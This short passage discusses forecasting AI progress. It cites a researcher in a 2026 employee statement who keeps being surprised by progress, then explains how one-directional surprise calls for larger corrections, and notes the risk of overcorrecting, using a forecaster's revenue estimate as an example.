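Some people inside the companies have repeatedly had to revise their predicted dates. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of AI companies, the researcher Stephanie Chan wrote that progress keeps surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised in both directions, so someone who is always surprised in the same direction should correct by more than the latest result alone suggests. Forecasters can also correct too far. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and by October he thought that might be too high.
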